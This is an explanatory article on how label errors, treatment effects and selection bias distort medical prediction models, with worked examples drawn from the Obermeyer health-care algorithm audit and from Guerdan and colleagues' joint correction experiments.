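With β at 0.4 and no false positives, this is 83%, so the doctor would fail to treat patients with a true risk of 60% or 80%. If she knows the rates, she can correct for this by lowering the threshold on the recorded risk to 30%. If α and β are equal, which researchers call symmetric noise, she needs no correction, because the formula gives 50% whatever their value. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, a model that made no correction for label error was much more accurate when the two rates were equal than when they were far apart.

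Even with symmetric noise, the predicted probabilities are wrong. If both error rates are 0.2, true risks of 10%, 50% and 90% become recorded risks of 26%, 50% and 74%. Only the 50% figure is right, so other thresholds no longer select the right patients. A hospital might enrol everyone with a risk above 10%, which is a more realistic policy for heart attacks than waiting for 50%. No recorded risk can be lower than 20% at these error rates, so applying the 10% threshold to the uncorrected predictions would enrol everybody.

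### When error rates differ between people

All of this assumes that everyone has the same α and β. A later paper, *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016), lets both rates vary from person to person. The label-error equation and its inverse still hold for each person, but a developer would need that person's rates to use them.

If each person's false-positive and false-negative label rates are equal and below 0.5, label errors can move recorded risks towards 50% but never across it, even when the rates differ between people. A 50% threshold therefore still classifies everyone the same way, but the ranking can change. Suppose one patient has a true risk of 30% and a label that is wrong 30% of the time, while another has a true risk of 40% and a label that is never wrong. Their recorded risks are 42% and 40%, so the patient at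 lower risk ranks higher.

| Pattern of label error | Ranking | 50% threshold | Predicted risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same rates for everyone, α and β unequal | Unchanged | Shifts | Wrong |
| Same rates for everyone, α and β equal | Unchanged | Unchanged | Wrong |
| Rates vary between people, α and β equal for each person | Can change | Unchanged | Wrong |
| Rates vary between people, α and β unequal | Can change | Can shift | Wrong |

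Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan also describe a pattern of varying errors that preserves the ranking. Roughly, errors must be most common for people whose true risk is near 50% and rarer towards either extreme, and the gap between the two rates must also change in a particular way. They consider this reasonable when people label data by hand, since annotators make more mistakes on hard cases. The assumption is less natural for heart attacks, because whether a doctor recognises one depends on the patient's symptoms and how often the patient sees a doctor. There is no obvious reason for either to depend on how close the patient's risk is to 50%.

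These results assume plenty of data and a flexible enough model. With limited data, label error does more damage. Under symmetric noise, a model's accuracy on the faulty labels will fall short of the best possible by some margin. Menon and colleagues show that the shortfall on the true outcomes can be up to 1/(1 − 2ρ) times as large, where ρ is the highest error rate for any person. At an error rate of 40%, it can be up to five times as large. They also cite earlier work showing that even symmetric noise can leave some standard training methods for linear models little better than guessing.

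Correcting everyone's risk with the same average pair of rates cannot repair a ranking that unequal rates have changed. The woman and man in the earlier example both had a true risk of 10%, but their recorded risks were 5% and 7% because doctors missed more attacks in women. If a developer assumes a miss rate of 40% for everyone and divides by 0.6, the figures become 8.3% and 11.7%. Both are closer to the truth, but the man still ranks above the woman, so the hospital still gives him its last available place.

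The same thing happens when the rates depend on a past decision. At the earlier miss rates of 40% outside the care programme and 10% within it, a patient outside with a true risk of 10% has a recorded risk of 6%, while an enrolled patient with a true risk of 8% has a recorded risk of 7.2%. To rank them correctly, the developer has to correct the risks of enrolled and unenrolled patients separately.

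### Right on average, wrong about individuals

Correction has a limit even when label error is the only threat and the developer knows the error rates exactly. For example, a developer who knows that doctors miss 10% of cases still does not know which cases they missed. *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* (Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes this limit.

Nagaraj and colleagues give the example of a disease that affects 10% of patients and a test that misses 10% of cases. Of 1,000 patients, 100 have the disease and 10 of those test negative. Only 1% of the results are wrong, but any of the 910 patients who test negative could be one of the 10. They call this a "lottery of mistakes".

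A prediction is regretful if a faulty label leads the developer to misjudge it, either as right when it is wrong or as wrong when it is right. The expected share of regretful predictions provably equals the probability that a label is wrong. This probability depends on the records and not on the model, so training a better model cannot lower that share.

To measure the effect, they took five clinical datasets, treated the labels as true, and changed 5%, 20% or 40% of the positive labels to negative. They then trained some models without correcting for the errors and others with Natarajan and colleagues' "surrogate loss", which adjusts the training objective for the known error rates. The table shows the results for simple logistic regression models on a dataset about patient deaths, with 40% of the positive labels changed.

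| Measure | No correction | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions that are wrong | 33.2% | 19.4% |
| Predictions that are regretful | 19.5% | 19.5% |
| Predictions that look right but are wrong | 17.3% | 5.8% |

The correction greatly improved accuracy, bringing the error rate down almost to the 19.0% that a corrected model achieved when only 5% of the positive labels were wrong. Gains were similar on the other four datasets when 40% of the positive labels were wrong. When only 5% were wrong, there was little to gain, and on one dataset the correction raised the error rate slightly, from 33.1% to 33.7%.

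The share of regretful predictions did not change, as expected, because the measure amounts to the share of labels that are wrong, and the correction was not meant to repair individual labels. The mix of regretful predictions did improve. Fewer predictions looked right when they were wrong, which is the dangerous kind of mistake in medicine, and more looked wrong when they were right. The second kind can also do harm, since a doctor may disregard good advice.

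The experiment supports correcting label error when it is the only problem and its rates are known. It also shows that the corrected model's average accuracy doesn't indicate which patients the model got wrong. About 70% of the patients in the dataset had a negative label that could have been false.

Nagaraj and colleagues propose a way to estimate which patients a model is most likely to get wrong. A developer uses the label error rates to generate many versions of what the true labels might have been, trains a model on each version, and counts how often the prediction for each patient disagrees with the patient's label in that version. A hospital could then leave the most doubtful cases to a doctor. In a test on patients with shock, with 20% of the positive labels changed, they withheld predictions for the most doubtful 40% of cases. The prediction error rate among the rest was 6.6% lower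 than when they used the model's own predicted probabilities to decide which cases to withhold. The method depends on the right label error rates, and they suggest that developers who are unsure assume a higher one.

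## What did the audit of a US health-care algorithm leave uncorrected?

Developers rarely know their label error rates, because the target outcome is not in the data. The US care-programme algorithm that used cost as its proxy label is an exception. Its auditors had the patients' costs and medical records, so they could compare the proxy with more direct measures of health.

### What the algorithm decided

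The programme gave patients with complex health needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional primary care appointments. Places were expensive, so the hospital chose candidates using a commercial algorithm that gave each patient a risk score. According to *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019), the hospital automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for enrolment and referred those above the 55th to their primary care doctors, who considered whether the programme would help them. By industry estimates, US health systems and insurers apply such tools to about 200 million people a year.

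The algorithm's inputs were the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. This was a conventional choice. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Obermeyer and colleagues obtained the 2013–2015 scores and records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at one large academic hospital. All the patients had insurance.

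### Accurate about cost, wrong about health

Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Clinical measurements also showed that, at any given score, Black patients had more severe high blood pressure, diabetes, kidney failure and anaemia.

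The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for Black and white patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and white patients $4,995. A developer who compared the predictions with recorded costs would have found little sign of racial bias.

The two results are consistent because the hospital spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients. Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including difficulty getting to a clinic, discrimination by doctors and lower trust in the health system. Whatever the reasons, an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' need for care.

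To estimate the effect on enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer ranking. They swapped a white patient just above the 97th percentile with a sicker Black patient just below it, and repeated this until Black and white patients near that threshold were equally healthy. In the simulation, the share of Black patients above the threshold rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### What a new label changed

The simulation used each patient's recorded health in the year the algorithm was supposed to predict, which no model could know in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also tested what a developer could achieve by changing the label. They trained three models the same way on the hospital's data, each with a different outcome as its label. One outcome was "avoidable" costs, which came from emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated highest-risk.

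| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group. It also made the model worse at predicting cost, which matters only if the hospital wants to predict cost.

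REFORMS's *Checklist for reporting ML-based science*, which its creators filled in for this audit as an example, shows that the models used 149 input features and a standard form of linear regression. The gain therefore came from the label rather than from a more sophisticated method.

The algorithm's manufacturer then repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer tried a new label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They planned to build the improvement into a later version of the algorithm.

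Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that "label biases are fixable". Their evidence supports this for the disparity they measured, about 16% of which remained with the new labels. But changing the labels did not correct other threats to the model's validity.

One uncorrected problem is that the number of chronic conditions is also a proxy for health, since it counts only diagnosed conditions. Black patients in the sample made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), even though they had more recorded conditions. If doctors missed more illness in Black patients as a result, the true disparity was larger than the measured one, and a model trained on the count would reproduce the error.

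Another uncorrected problem is that sickness may not be a good guide to who will benefit. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that finding the patients whom the programme would help most requires an estimate of its effect on each person. Health systems avoid this by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Even a model that predicted health perfectly would depend on that assumption. It could give a place to someone whose illness closer supervision would not improve, ahead of a healthier patient whom a nurse could keep out of hospital.

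### The same data, split by enrolment

Guerdan and colleagues argue that the audit's analysis of measurement error assumed that enrolment in the programme had no effect on patients' later costs and health. If enrolment does affect them, the cost label may have different error rates for patients inside and outside the programme.

Guerdan and colleagues tested this on a synthetic dataset that the auditors had published in place of the real records to protect patients' privacy. It reproduces the real records' averages and the relationships between variables. Costs and numbers of chronic conditions are not yes-or-no outcomes, so Guerdan and colleagues split both at the 55th percentile, the hospital's threshold for referring patients to a doctor. They treated patients above the cut for conditions as truly high-need and patients above the cut for cost as labeled high-need. The false-positive rate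 α is the share of patients with few conditions who had high costs, and the false-negative rate β is the share of patients with many conditions who had low costs.

| Patients | Number | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 48,784 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Not enrolled | 48,332 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| Enrolled | 452 | 0.64 | 0.13 |

The false-positive and false-negative rates for all patients were almost the same as those for unenrolled patients, who made up 99% of the total. Among enrollees, false positives were much more common and false negatives much rarer.

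Closer supervision could produce both differences, much as it could for heart-attack diagnoses. The bills for extra appointments may push a patient with one mild condition over the cost cutoff, which raises α. Regular care may also make a very sick patient's spending reflect the illness more closely, which lowers β. Obermeyer and colleagues note that such programmes increase spending on primary care and help at home. But the programmes also aim to prevent emergencies, which would reduce costs, so they could raise or lower any one patient's overall spending.

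To check the synthetic data, Guerdan and colleagues ran the generating software again on the artificial records and recalculated the rates. The rates for enrollees barely changed, to 0.65 and 0.14. This suggests that the software does not create such a gap by itself, though confirming the exact figures would require the confidential records.

### An impossible probability

Suppose a developer keeps cost as the label and tries to correct it with the rates for all patients. Guerdan and colleagues did not do the calculations for this case, which need only the rates in the table and the label-error equation from the previous section.

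Take an enrollee whose true probability of high need is 0.5. At the enrollees' error rates, the probability that the label will show high need is

(1 − 0.13) × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.5 = 0.755.

The developer subtracts the overall α and divides by 1 − α − β, which is 0.25:

(0.755 − 0.37) / 0.25 = 1.54.

No probability can exceed 1, so the corrected figure is meaningless. With the enrollees' own rates, the same correction gives (0.755 − 0.64) / 0.23 = 0.5, which is the right answer.

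Using the overall rates gives an impossible result for every enrollee, however healthy or sick, not only for the patient in the example.

| True probability of high need | Probability in the cost data | Corrected with the rates for all patients | Corrected with the rates for enrollees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 1.08 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.755 | 1.54 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.87 | 2.00 | 1 |

If the developer's software caps probabilities at 1, all enrollees will appear certain to have high need, and the model will no longer distinguish the sick from the healthy. The uncorrected probabilities would at least have ranked enrollees correctly, provided the error rates are the same for all of them.

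Part of the problem is that dividing by 0.25 multiplies any error in the recorded probability or in α by four, so a proxy as weak as cost is hard to correct even when the rates are only slightly wrong. A result of 1.54 is at least an obvious warning. If the two groups' rates had been closer together, the corrected figures would have been wrong but plausible, and the developer might not have noticed the error.

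The overall rates work well for unenrolled patients. One with a true probability of 0.5 has a recorded probability of 0.49, which the correction turns into 0.48. In this hospital, ignoring enrolment would have made the figures badly wrong for the 452 enrolled patients and left them nearly right for the other 48,332. It would cause more error if the programme enrolled a third of the hospital's patients, because the overall rates would then be inaccurate for both groups.

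### How much the re-analysis proves

The gap in error rates could reflect differences between patients that existed before enrolment, rather than an effect of the programme. As Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge, patients were not randomly assigned to it.

One such difference comes from how the hospital chose candidates. The score predicted cost, so patients who were likely to be expensive scored high whatever their health. For example, a patient with a single chronic condition might need a very expensive drug. The drug appears in the patient's claims and raises the score, so the doctor enrols the patient. The next year's costs are high again, and the patient counts as a false positive even if the programme had no effect. Very sick patients with low costs tend to have low scores and stay out of the programme, which leaves few false negatives among enrollees. Selection alone would therefore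 push both rates in the directions that Guerdan and colleagues found.

Doctors' decisions add to the uncertainty. The hospital automatically identified patients with scores above the top threshold. These patients made up 3% of the audit's observations, but enrollees made up only 1.3%, so many of those identified cannot have enrolled. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute enrolment largely to how doctors responded to the scores, along with administrative rules such as excluding people in nursing homes. Comparing enrollees with unenrolled patients who had the same score would remove some of the differences between the two groups, but not those that only the doctor could see.

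The overall rates are wrong for enrollees whether supervision or selection causes the gap, but the remedy depends on the cause. If the cause is supervision, a developer can use one pair of rates for enrollees and another for everyone else. If it is selection, the rates probably vary with the score, so two pairs would still be wrong for many patients in each group.

None of this overturns the audit's main finding. Obermeyer and colleagues wanted to explain a racial disparity, and they replaced the cost label instead of adjusting it with estimated error rates, so the impossible probabilities are not a mistake in their work. They also report several experiments to rule out a large effect of the programme on their health measures, because such an effect would have made it hard to judge the algorithm's predictions of health. They checked whether the programme affected Black and white patients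 differently and found no sign that it did. Guerdan and colleagues cite that check and consider the main results unlikely to change.

The check is important because the small number of enrollees is only a partial defence. They are a tiny share of all patients but probably a much larger share of those with the highest scores, where the audit compared averages of 4.8 and 3.8 conditions. If enrolment affected health, it could shift both averages. To create the gap between them, however, the effect would have to differ by race, or Black and white patients with the same score would have to enrol at very different rates.

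The re-analysis does expose an assumption about costs that a developer could easily carry over from the audit into a correction. Following common reporting standards might not reveal it. The REFORMS checklist notes that the auditors did not report how much data was missing, why their sample was representative or where they expected their findings not to hold, but it has no question about whether the decision under study changes the outcome.

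Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare for an autumn 2025 course still present the audit as a rare opportunity to measure racial disparities with access to an algorithm's predictions, its ingredients and patients' outcomes. But Guerdan and colleagues used the public dataset, which omits the patient details needed to retrain the algorithm, so they could not measure how much the difference in error rates would alter its predictions.

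## What happened when errors were corrected singly and together?

To measure how much such errors change a model's predictions, researchers need data with known true outcomes. Guerdan and colleagues generated one dataset and added errors to two real ones. They compared single corrections with their own method, which corrects for label error, treatment effects and selection bias together.

### How the joint correction works

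Suppose a hospital wants to predict each patient's risk of a heart attack outside the care programme. Training only on patients who stayed out deals with the treatment effect, but their labels still contain errors and too few of them are frail. The joint correction handles both problems in three steps, each with its own part of the data:

1. Estimate the label error rates, α and β, for patients outside the programme.
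2. Train a model to estimate each patient's chance of staying outside, given the recorded facts.
3. Train the risk model on the patients who stayed outside, using weights to correct the sample and a "surrogate loss" to correct for label error.

To predict risk inside the programme, the developer repeats the steps with enrolled patients, who have their own α and β.

A patient's weight is the share of all patients who stayed outside, divided by that patient's chance of staying outside. If 200 of 1,000 patients are frail, and 20% of the frail patients and 95% of the others stay outside, the training sample has 800 patients, only 40 of them frail. Each frail patient gets a weight of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and each of the others gets 0.8 / 0.95, or about 0.84. The 40 frail patients now count as 160 and the other 760 as 640, so frail patients make up a fifth of the weighted sample, as they do in the population.

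The surrogate loss takes more explaining. A loss is a penalty for a bad prediction, and training a model means finding the predictions with the lowest average penalty. Write loss(1) for the penalty a prediction deserves if the patient had a heart attack, and loss(0) for the penalty if not. The developer would like to use the true outcome to choose between them but has only the record. The surrogate loss mixes the two penalties:

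- for a recorded positive, [(1 − α) × loss(1) − β × loss(0)] / (1 − α − β)
- for a recorded negative, [(1 − β) × loss(0) − α × loss(1)] / (1 − α − β).

With α at 0.1 and β at 0.3, the divisor is 0.6. A recorded positive then has a loss of 1.5 × loss(1) − 0.5 × loss(0), and a recorded negative has a loss of 1.17 × loss(0) − 0.17 × loss(1).

These penalties look odd, but they are right on average. A patient who had a heart attack has a 70% chance of a positive record and a 30% chance of a negative one. Weighting the two penalties by those chances gives

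- 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.17 = 1 for the multiple of loss(1)
- −0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.17 = 0 for the multiple of loss(0).

So the average penalty is exactly loss(1), the penalty the developer wanted. For a patient who had no attack, the chances are 10% and 90%, and the same sum gives loss(0). Natarajan and colleagues devised this loss for data with one pair of error rates. Guerdan and colleagues gave each decision its own pair and added the weights.

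The surrogate loss is noisier than an ordinary one. A common loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. For a predicted risk of 80%, this is 0.22 if the patient had an attack and 1.61 if not. The surrogate version is −0.47 for a recorded positive and 1.84 for a recorded negative. The gap between the two values is two-thirds larger than before, so a single wrong label changes the model more. This gap keeps growing as α + β approaches 1.

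### Assumptions and anchors

The method is right on average only if several assumptions hold. The most stringent, according to Guerdan and colleagues, is that there is no unmeasured confounding, such as breathlessness that a doctor never wrote down. Every patient must also have had some chance of receiving each decision, because weighting can't make up for a kind of patient who always received the same one. Finally, the error rates must be the same for everyone who received the same decision.

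The developer also has to find those rates. The label-error equation is a straight line, so two points on it are enough to work out α and β. Each point requires knowing a true risk. Guerdan and colleagues call this an anchor assumption and describe three of them.

| Anchor | What the developer assumes | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | Some patients have no risk at all | The lowest recorded risk is α |
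| Maximum | Some patients are certain to have the outcome | The highest recorded risk is 1 − β |
| Base rate | The average true risk is a known figure | A link between α and β, which gives one if the other is known |

Any two of these are enough. For example, if recorded risks run from 10% to 70%, the minimum and maximum anchors give an α of 0.1 and a β of 0.3.

Suppose, though, that the highest true risk of a heart attack among the patients is 85% rather than 100%. At the same error rates, the highest recorded risk would be 61%, and the developer would conclude that β is 0.39. The correction would then turn a true risk of 50% into 59% and overstate every other risk by the same proportion, and the developer could not detect the mistake from the data.

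A base rate may be easier to defend, since medical researchers estimate how many heart attacks go undiagnosed. But the method requires the average risk across all patients if every one of them received the same decision, and a survey of patients who happened to stay outside the programme does not quite provide that.

### The synthetic experiment

The first experiment used simulated people who differed in a single characteristic, a number between −1 and 1. Their risk without treatment rose and fell in waves as this number increased, and their risk with treatment followed a different curve. The chance of treatment rose steadily from 15% to 85% across the range, so untreated people were scarce at one end, which introduced selection bias. Every model had to predict the outcome without treatment. Guerdan and colleagues added label errors to the untreated outcomes only, using five combinations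 of α and β that each summed to 0.4.

The table shows the percentage of correct predictions with 60,000 samples, averaged over ten runs.

| Model | α = 0, β = 0.4 | α = 0.1, β = 0.3 | α = 0.2, β = 0.2 | α = 0.3, β = 0.1 | α = 0.4, β = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 54.2 | 53.0 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 46.8 |
| Perfect labels, treatment ignored | 61.6 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 61.0 | 60.5 |
| Treatment modelled, labels uncorrected | 51.4 | 68.2 | 75.1 | 67.8 | 61.9 |
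| Joint correction, estimated error rates | 69.1 | 66.0 | 66.6 | 68.4 | 64.6 |
| Joint correction, known error rates | 73.7 | 73.4 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 75.0 |
| Ideal model | 77.1 | 77.1 | 77.0 | 76.8 | 76.9 |

The ideal model was trained on everyone's true untreated outcome. It scored only 77% because the outcomes were partly random. A person with a 70% risk, for example, has a 30% chance of not having the outcome.

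A model that had perfect labels but did not account for treatment scored about 61%, some 16 points below the ideal, because it learned a blend of the treated and untreated curves. This is the best case for correcting the labels alone, since no real correction could beat perfect labels. The three models without the joint correction had stopped improving by 50,000 samples, so more data didn't help.

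Modelling treatment alone gave much less consistent results, from 51% to 75%. It did best when the two error rates were equal, because a 50% threshold is then still correct, and worst when β was 0.4 and α was zero.

Modelling treatment raised accuracy by 20 points when the label error rates were equal but lowered it by about 3 when every label error was a false negative, which is direct evidence that the errors interact. That drop is the only case in the table where a single correction did worse than none, and with a standard error of nearly 2 points, it could be due to chance. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that a single correction can be insufficient than that it can do harm. It varied only the label errors, so it can't show how the results depend on the size of the treatment effect or the severity of the selection bias.

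With known error rates, the joint correction scored between 72.5% and 75%. It was the best practical model in four of the five settings, although developers rarely know the error rates, which limits how practical it is. In the fifth setting, where the error rates were equal, the model that did not correct the labels beat it by 2.5 points. The labels needed no correction there, and the noise that the surrogate loss adds may have reduced the joint correction's accuracy.

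### When the developer has to estimate the rates

The joint correction lost much of its advantage when it had to estimate the error rates from the data. Its accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. In two of the five settings it was less accurate than modelling treatment alone, by 2 points in one and by more than 8 (66.6% against 75.1%) when the error rates were equal. In a third it was ahead by less than a point. It had a large lead only when all the errors were false negatives, where it was ahead by nearly 18 points. Its average accuracy over the five settings was 66.9%, against 64.9% for the treatment-only model.

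These estimates had almost ideal conditions. Guerdan and colleagues used the minimum and maximum anchors and say both hold exactly in this experiment. By their formula for untreated risk, the highest risk is actually about 95%, but that would change the estimate of β by only about 0.03. They attribute the loss of accuracy to errors in the estimated rates and weights. The use of anchors may be part of the problem, because this method takes α and β from the lowest and highest predictions of a fitted model, which can be far off even when the model is good on average.

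Reweighting followed the same pattern. Guerdan and colleagues also tested the surrogate loss without the weights. When the error rates were known, adding the weights improved accuracy by 5 to 7 points. When the rates were estimated, adding the weights made little difference in three settings and reduced accuracy by 1 to 3 points in the other two. With only false negatives, the unweighted version scored 72.4% with estimated rates but 67.1% with the true ones. Better knowledge of the error rates should not make a model worse, so some of the differences in the table are probably due to chance variation in training.

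An earlier workshop abstract on the method, *Counterfactual Decision Support Under Treatment-Conditional Outcome Measurement Error*, was more optimistic. It reported that the method matched an ideal model when the error rates were known and that it "retains performance given moderate bias" in estimates of them. The full paper's results are harder to reconcile with the second claim.

### Health insurance in Oregon and job training

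Guerdan and colleagues then turned to two real studies. One was of a lottery Oregon held in 2008 for the chance to enrol in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. (The paper calls it Medicare, which mainly covers older people.) The data covered 12,994 people who lived alone, and the models used 58 facts about each person to predict whether a doctor would diagnose a new chronic condition within a year. Only about 30% of winners enrolled, so the "treatment" was winning the lottery rather than having insurance.

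The second dataset, JOBS, came from a US job-training programme for people on low incomes. It combined 722 people from a randomised trial with 2,490 from the general population, who had more education and higher incomes. The models predicted unemployment.

A lottery or a randomised trial rules out unmeasured confounding, which made these studies useful for testing. Guerdan and colleagues introduced label error by changing some of the untreated people's outcomes at chosen rates. They introduced selection bias by dropping better-off lottery winners from the Oregon training data and including the general-population group in the JOBS training data. They then tested the models on randomised people with correct labels.

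Nobody can observe what would have happened to a lottery winner who had lost, so the models' accuracy could not be measured. Each model's estimate of the average treatment effect was therefore compared with the effect reported in earlier research. Winning the Oregon lottery raised new diagnoses by 1.5 percentage points, perhaps because people with insurance see doctors more often. Job training reduced unemployment by 7.7 percentage points.

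In Oregon, the models that ignored treatment seemed to do well. They predict the same risk for a person with or without treatment, so their estimate of any effect is close to zero. This was nearly right in Oregon, where the true effect was 1.5 points. The same models did poorly on JOBS, where an estimate of zero is off by 7.7 points. Someone who ran only the Oregon test could have concluded that treatment effects were safe to ignore.

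Modelling treatment without correcting the labels made the estimates very sensitive to label error. For example, suppose that 20% of untrained people become unemployed and training cuts this to 12.3%. If the data miss 40% of the unemployment among untrained people but none among trained people, the recorded rates are 12% and 12.3%, and training appears to have no benefit.

When the error rates were known, the joint correction did about as well as a model trained on the true outcomes, at every level of label error. Reweighting did not help on either dataset. Guerdan and colleagues suggest that their neural networks were flexible enough to learn the right pattern from the skewed samples without it.

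Problems appeared again when the rates were estimated. The minimum and base-rate anchors worked well together, but any pair that included the maximum anchor gave poor results. To find out why, the researchers trained a model on the true Oregon outcomes. Its lowest predicted risks were almost zero, as the minimum anchor requires. Its highest were about 85% for people who lost the lottery and 81% for people who won, so nobody was certain to receive a diagnosis and the maximum anchor was false.

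A false maximum anchor inflates each group's risks by a different amount. With the minimum anchor as the other half of the pair, the correction in effect divides the losers' risks by 0.85 and the winners' by 0.81. If the true average risks were 30% and 31.5%, the corrected figures would be 35.3% and 38.9%, and an effect of 1.5 points would look like 3.6. (These averages are invented.)

A developer in the field could not repeat the check that exposed this, because it requires the true outcomes. The researchers also needed those outcomes to get the base rate that made the method work. Guerdan and colleagues conclude that developers should choose anchors in close consultation with experts on the subject.

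The experiments support the claim that making either correction alone can leave a model far from the truth. They don't show that a developer should always prefer the joint correction, which was sometimes worse than a simpler model when it relied on estimated error rates. The warning about false confidence also applies to the joint correction, because a developer who relied on the maximum anchor in Oregon would have adjusted for all three problems and still reported the wrong effect.

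### Replacing the anchors with true outcomes

A developer who can obtain the true outcome for some people does not need anchors. Shen, Isenberg and colleagues (2025) used this approach in *Integrating Misclassified EHR Outcomes with Validated Outcomes from a Non-probability Sample* to study whether high blood pressure leads to Alzheimer's disease. Doctors can misdiagnose Alzheimer's, and only a brain autopsy can show for certain whether a person had it. Some members of a long-running dementia study in Washington state had agreed to an autopsy, so the researchers could calculate α and β by comparing those members' diagnoses with their autopsy results.

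People who agree to an autopsy are not a random sample, so correcting the labels with autopsy results may introduce selection bias. Shen and colleagues estimated each person's chance of being in the autopsy group and used it to weight the autopsy results. They then combined those results with an estimate based on everyone's diagnoses, which they corrected by dividing the apparent effect by 1 − α − β. They report that the combined method reduced bias and gave more precise estimates.

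The method still assumes that there is no unmeasured confounding and that the model of who joins the autopsy group is correct. It also assumes that diagnoses are equally accurate for people with and without high blood pressure, the kind of assumption Guerdan and colleagues criticised in the health-care audit. If people with high blood pressure see doctors more often, doctors may diagnose a larger share of their Alzheimer's cases, in which case one pair of error rates will not fit both groups.

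### Errors that vary from patient to patient

Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, dropped the assumption of uniform error rates for one common label error. Hospitals often record untested patients as healthy. If the tests are perfect, there are no false positives, and a sick patient's chance of a false negative is the chance that doctors did not order the test. That chance differs between patients and may depend on their sex or race.

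The method starts by training a model only on tested patients. It then uses the model's predictions as provisional labels for untested patients, retrains on everyone, and repeats until the predictions stabilize. During retraining, an extra term lowers the predicted risk of untested patients, most strongly for those whom doctors would usually have tested.

In simulations where doctors tested a quarter of patients, Chang and Wiens compared this method with simpler ones using AUC, a measure of how well a model ranks people. They repeated the comparison with many patterns of illness.

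| Model | Median AUC | Lowest AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on tested patients only | 0.815 | 0.623 |
| Joint method | 0.787 | 0.768 |

A model that treated the untested patients' negative labels as correct had a median of only 0.657. Discarding those patients avoids their false labels but leaves a skewed sample. Discarding them worked better in a typical simulation, but did much worse than the joint method in the least favourable one. The joint method also treated the two groups of patients more equally.

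The researchers also tested the method on records of 5,301 hospital patients, some of whom developed sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. About 90% of these patients had received the relevant test, so the researchers treated the records as true and simulated doctors who tested fewer people. The joint method had a median AUC of 0.620, higher than any other practical method, including training on tested patients only. A model given the true labels reached only 0.633. The joint method cannot learn about patients whom doctors never test, and it requires that the recorded facts be enough to predict the illness.

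### Reporting a range instead of one figure

Even with unmeasured confounding, a developer can work out a range of possible answers. *Predictive Performance Comparison of Decision Policies Under Confounding* (Guerdan, Coston and colleagues, 2024) does this when it compares the accuracy of a proposed way of making decisions with that of the current one.

The main idea is to ignore uncertainty that affects both options equally. Suppose doctors reject 930 of 1,000 patients for a programme, so nobody learns how those patients would have fared in it. An algorithm would reject 900 of the same patients and accept the other 30. The 900 unknown outcomes affect the accuracy of both options equally, so only the 30 disputed patients create uncertainty about which is more accurate. They can change the difference in accuracy by at most 3 percentage points either way. Calculating a separate range for each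 option, with all 930 outcomes unknown, would give a far wider range for the difference.

A developer can narrow the range further by assuming a limit on how strongly unrecorded facts influenced the decisions. The data can't confirm that limit, but the developer can state it openly and try other limits.

Guerdan and colleagues applied the method to the public data from the health-care audit. They compared enrolment by the cost algorithm alone with the existing system, in which doctors saw the algorithm's score and decided, by measuring the share of rejections that were correct. The results suggested that the algorithm alone would do worse for patients overall and for every subgroup except white patients under 65. The older approach, which calculates separate ranges, could support that conclusion only for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers don't consider this assessment conclusive,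 partly because the data are synthetic. They also acknowledge that the method doesn't address wider measurement problems. It therefore gives up the label correction of their 2023 paper in exchange for a weaker assumption about confounding.

*Treatment Policy Design in the Presence of Measurement Error* (2026) also derives ranges for cases where the data measure a background factor badly, as a crude frailty score might measure true frailty. The ranges hold for any pattern of error in the score, provided the score is related to the treatment and the outcome only through true frailty. The paper does not cover errors in the outcome itself.

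### Two chances to get the correction right

Another approach adds a backup to a joint correction to make it less fragile. In *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) wanted to estimate the average rating that people would give an AI system's answers. Their raters differed from the system's eventual users, and some raters dropped out, so the sample was skewed in two ways. They had an AI model imitate raters of different backgrounds and used its ratings to help predict the human ones.

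The method predicts a rating for every case in the target population and averages the predictions. It then compares predictions with real ratings in the skewed sample, weights the errors to make the sample representative, and adds their average to the estimate. If the predictions are perfect, there are no errors to weight, so bad weights do no harm. If the weights are right, adding the average weighted error cancels the bias in the predictions. Statisticians call such a method doubly robust because only the predictions or the weights need to be good, not both.

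The researchers measured how often a 95% confidence interval contained the true average, which should happen 95% of the time. They used a synthetic dataset and two collections of real conversations, PRISM and DICES, with simulated differences between raters and users.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the human ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Weights only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
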